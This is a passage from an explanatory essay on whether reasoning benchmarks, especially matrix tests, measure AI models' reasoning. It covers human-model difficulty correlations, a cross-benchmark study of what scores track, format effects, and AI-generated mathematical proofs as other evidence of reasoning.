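Researchers can also compare models with people by testing whether the same problems are hard for both. Haznitrama and colleagues ranked the conditions of their tests by difficulty for each person and each model. The typical correlation between two people's rankings was 0.79. Gemini 3 Pro's ranking agreed with the human one to the same degree, and GPT-5's correlation was 0.72. The other eight models had correlations close to zero or negative. Haznitrama and colleagues conclude that only Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 show human-like sensitivity to difficulty.

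However, the comparison appears to cover only the benchmark's other two tests, the search for hidden tokens and a card-sorting test in which the solver has to notice that the sorting rule has changed. Together they have ten conditions, which vary in such things as difficulty and whether the test uses text or images. In the token search, people did about equally well with text and images, while many models did much worse with images. A low correlation may therefore reflect the models' poor vision more than a different way of reasoning, and it is not direct evidence about matrices.

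### Whether reasoning benchmarks measure reasoning

A much larger study casts doubt on the ability that matrix scores are supposed to indicate. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and analysed the 48 that produced usable rankings. They grouped the benchmarks by what each is meant to measure. If these groupings are right, two reasoning benchmarks should rank the models more similarly than a reasoning benchmark and a knowledge benchmark do.

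Models' rankings on reasoning benchmarks often agreed about as well with their rankings on knowledge benchmarks as with one another. Desai and colleagues found the same pattern in the models' answers to individual questions. For each pair of benchmarks, they predicted held-back answers in two ways, giving each model either one ability score for both benchmarks or a separate score for each. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, separate scores improved the predictions by 0.016 when both benchmarks tested reasoning and by 0.011 when one tested reasoning and the other knowledge. Reasoning therefore seemed to differ no more from knowledge than one kind of reasoning did from another.

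The method can detect a difference when there is a clear one. Some benchmarks test whether a model refuses harmful requests, and others test whether it wrongly refuses harmless ones. For pairs of these benchmarks, separate scores improved the predictions by 0.062.

Reasoning and knowledge also go together in people, because both are related to g. Desai and colleagues acknowledge that they did not remove the effect of a dominant general factor, which might hide a smaller, distinct reasoning ability. But psychologists have other evidence that reasoning and knowledge differ in people. Hebb's patient, for example, did well on language tests and badly on nonverbal ones after brain surgery. Until researchers have comparable evidence for models, a high score on a reasoning benchmark may reflect only that the model is good at most things.

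The format of a benchmark can also affect how models rank more than its subject does. Desai and colleagues studied benchmarks for reasoning, comprehension and refusal that used multiple choice, an exact written answer, or an answer graded by another language model. Sharing a format predicted similar rankings about twice as strongly as sharing a subject did. Matrix scores may have the same problem, since some models' results changed considerably when they had to write the missing string instead of choosing it.

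A benchmark does not always measure what its name suggests. In one question from a well-known test of social bias, Maria and John often go to the gym, and the model has to say which of them is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A biased model might choose John, but so might a model that reasons badly, and scores on this benchmark correlated more strongly with scores on reasoning benchmarks than with scores on other bias benchmarks. Researchers could check in the same way whether scores on image matrices correlate more strongly with scores on reasoning tests or on vision tests.

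### Low scores and a mathematical proof

If a matrix score is a poor guide to a model's reasoning, then a low score does not show that the model can't reason. GPT-5 did much better on text matrices than on image ones, though the two sets used different rules. The search for hidden tokens provides a cleaner comparison. On its hard level, GPT-5 scored 0.63 with images alone and 0.99 when the researchers added text containing only information already in the images, so it could do the task once it had that information in a form it could use.

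Mathematical research offers a different kind of evidence. In October 2026, OpenAI announced in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* that its models had proved the local smoothing conjecture. The conjecture, which Christopher Sogge proposed in 1991, implies that waves can't stay extremely focused for long. Mathematicians had proved it in two dimensions in 2019, and OpenAI's models proved it in all dimensions. InternetUA's *Зламав гіпотезу 1991 року* (2026) dates the proof to 18 October and reports that a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, followed the next day. The proof also settles two other famous problems, the Kakeya conjecture and Stein's restriction conjecture. According to 杨's *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题* (2026), its key idea was a newly constructed equation.

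Most of the problems with matrix scores do not apply to this proof. The models had no list of answers to choose from, and no complete proof existed for them to memorise. A shortcut that produced a wrong argument would have failed the computer check. The proof is itself advanced mathematics, so no correlations with other tests are needed to conclude that the models can do it.

Preparation also matters less, because the claim is only that the models can do mathematics, whether or not they have studied it. The proof is not a pure measure of fluid intelligence, since research mathematics draws on a great deal of knowledge, which Cattell would have called crystallized. But special training does not explain every such result. OpenAI's *model disproves discrete geometry conjecture* describes another open problem that AI solved in 2026, and that proof came from a general-purpose model that OpenAI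 had not trained specifically for mathematics.

Haznitrama and colleagues tested older models than the ones that produced these proofs. But if a model had proved the local smoothing conjecture and then solved only 30% of a set of image matrices, its low score would be better explained by poor vision or the way the researchers had set up the test than by an inability to reason. By contrast, the network MLRN solved nearly every item in PGM's neutral regime, but it can't attempt a proof because it can only choose a panel.
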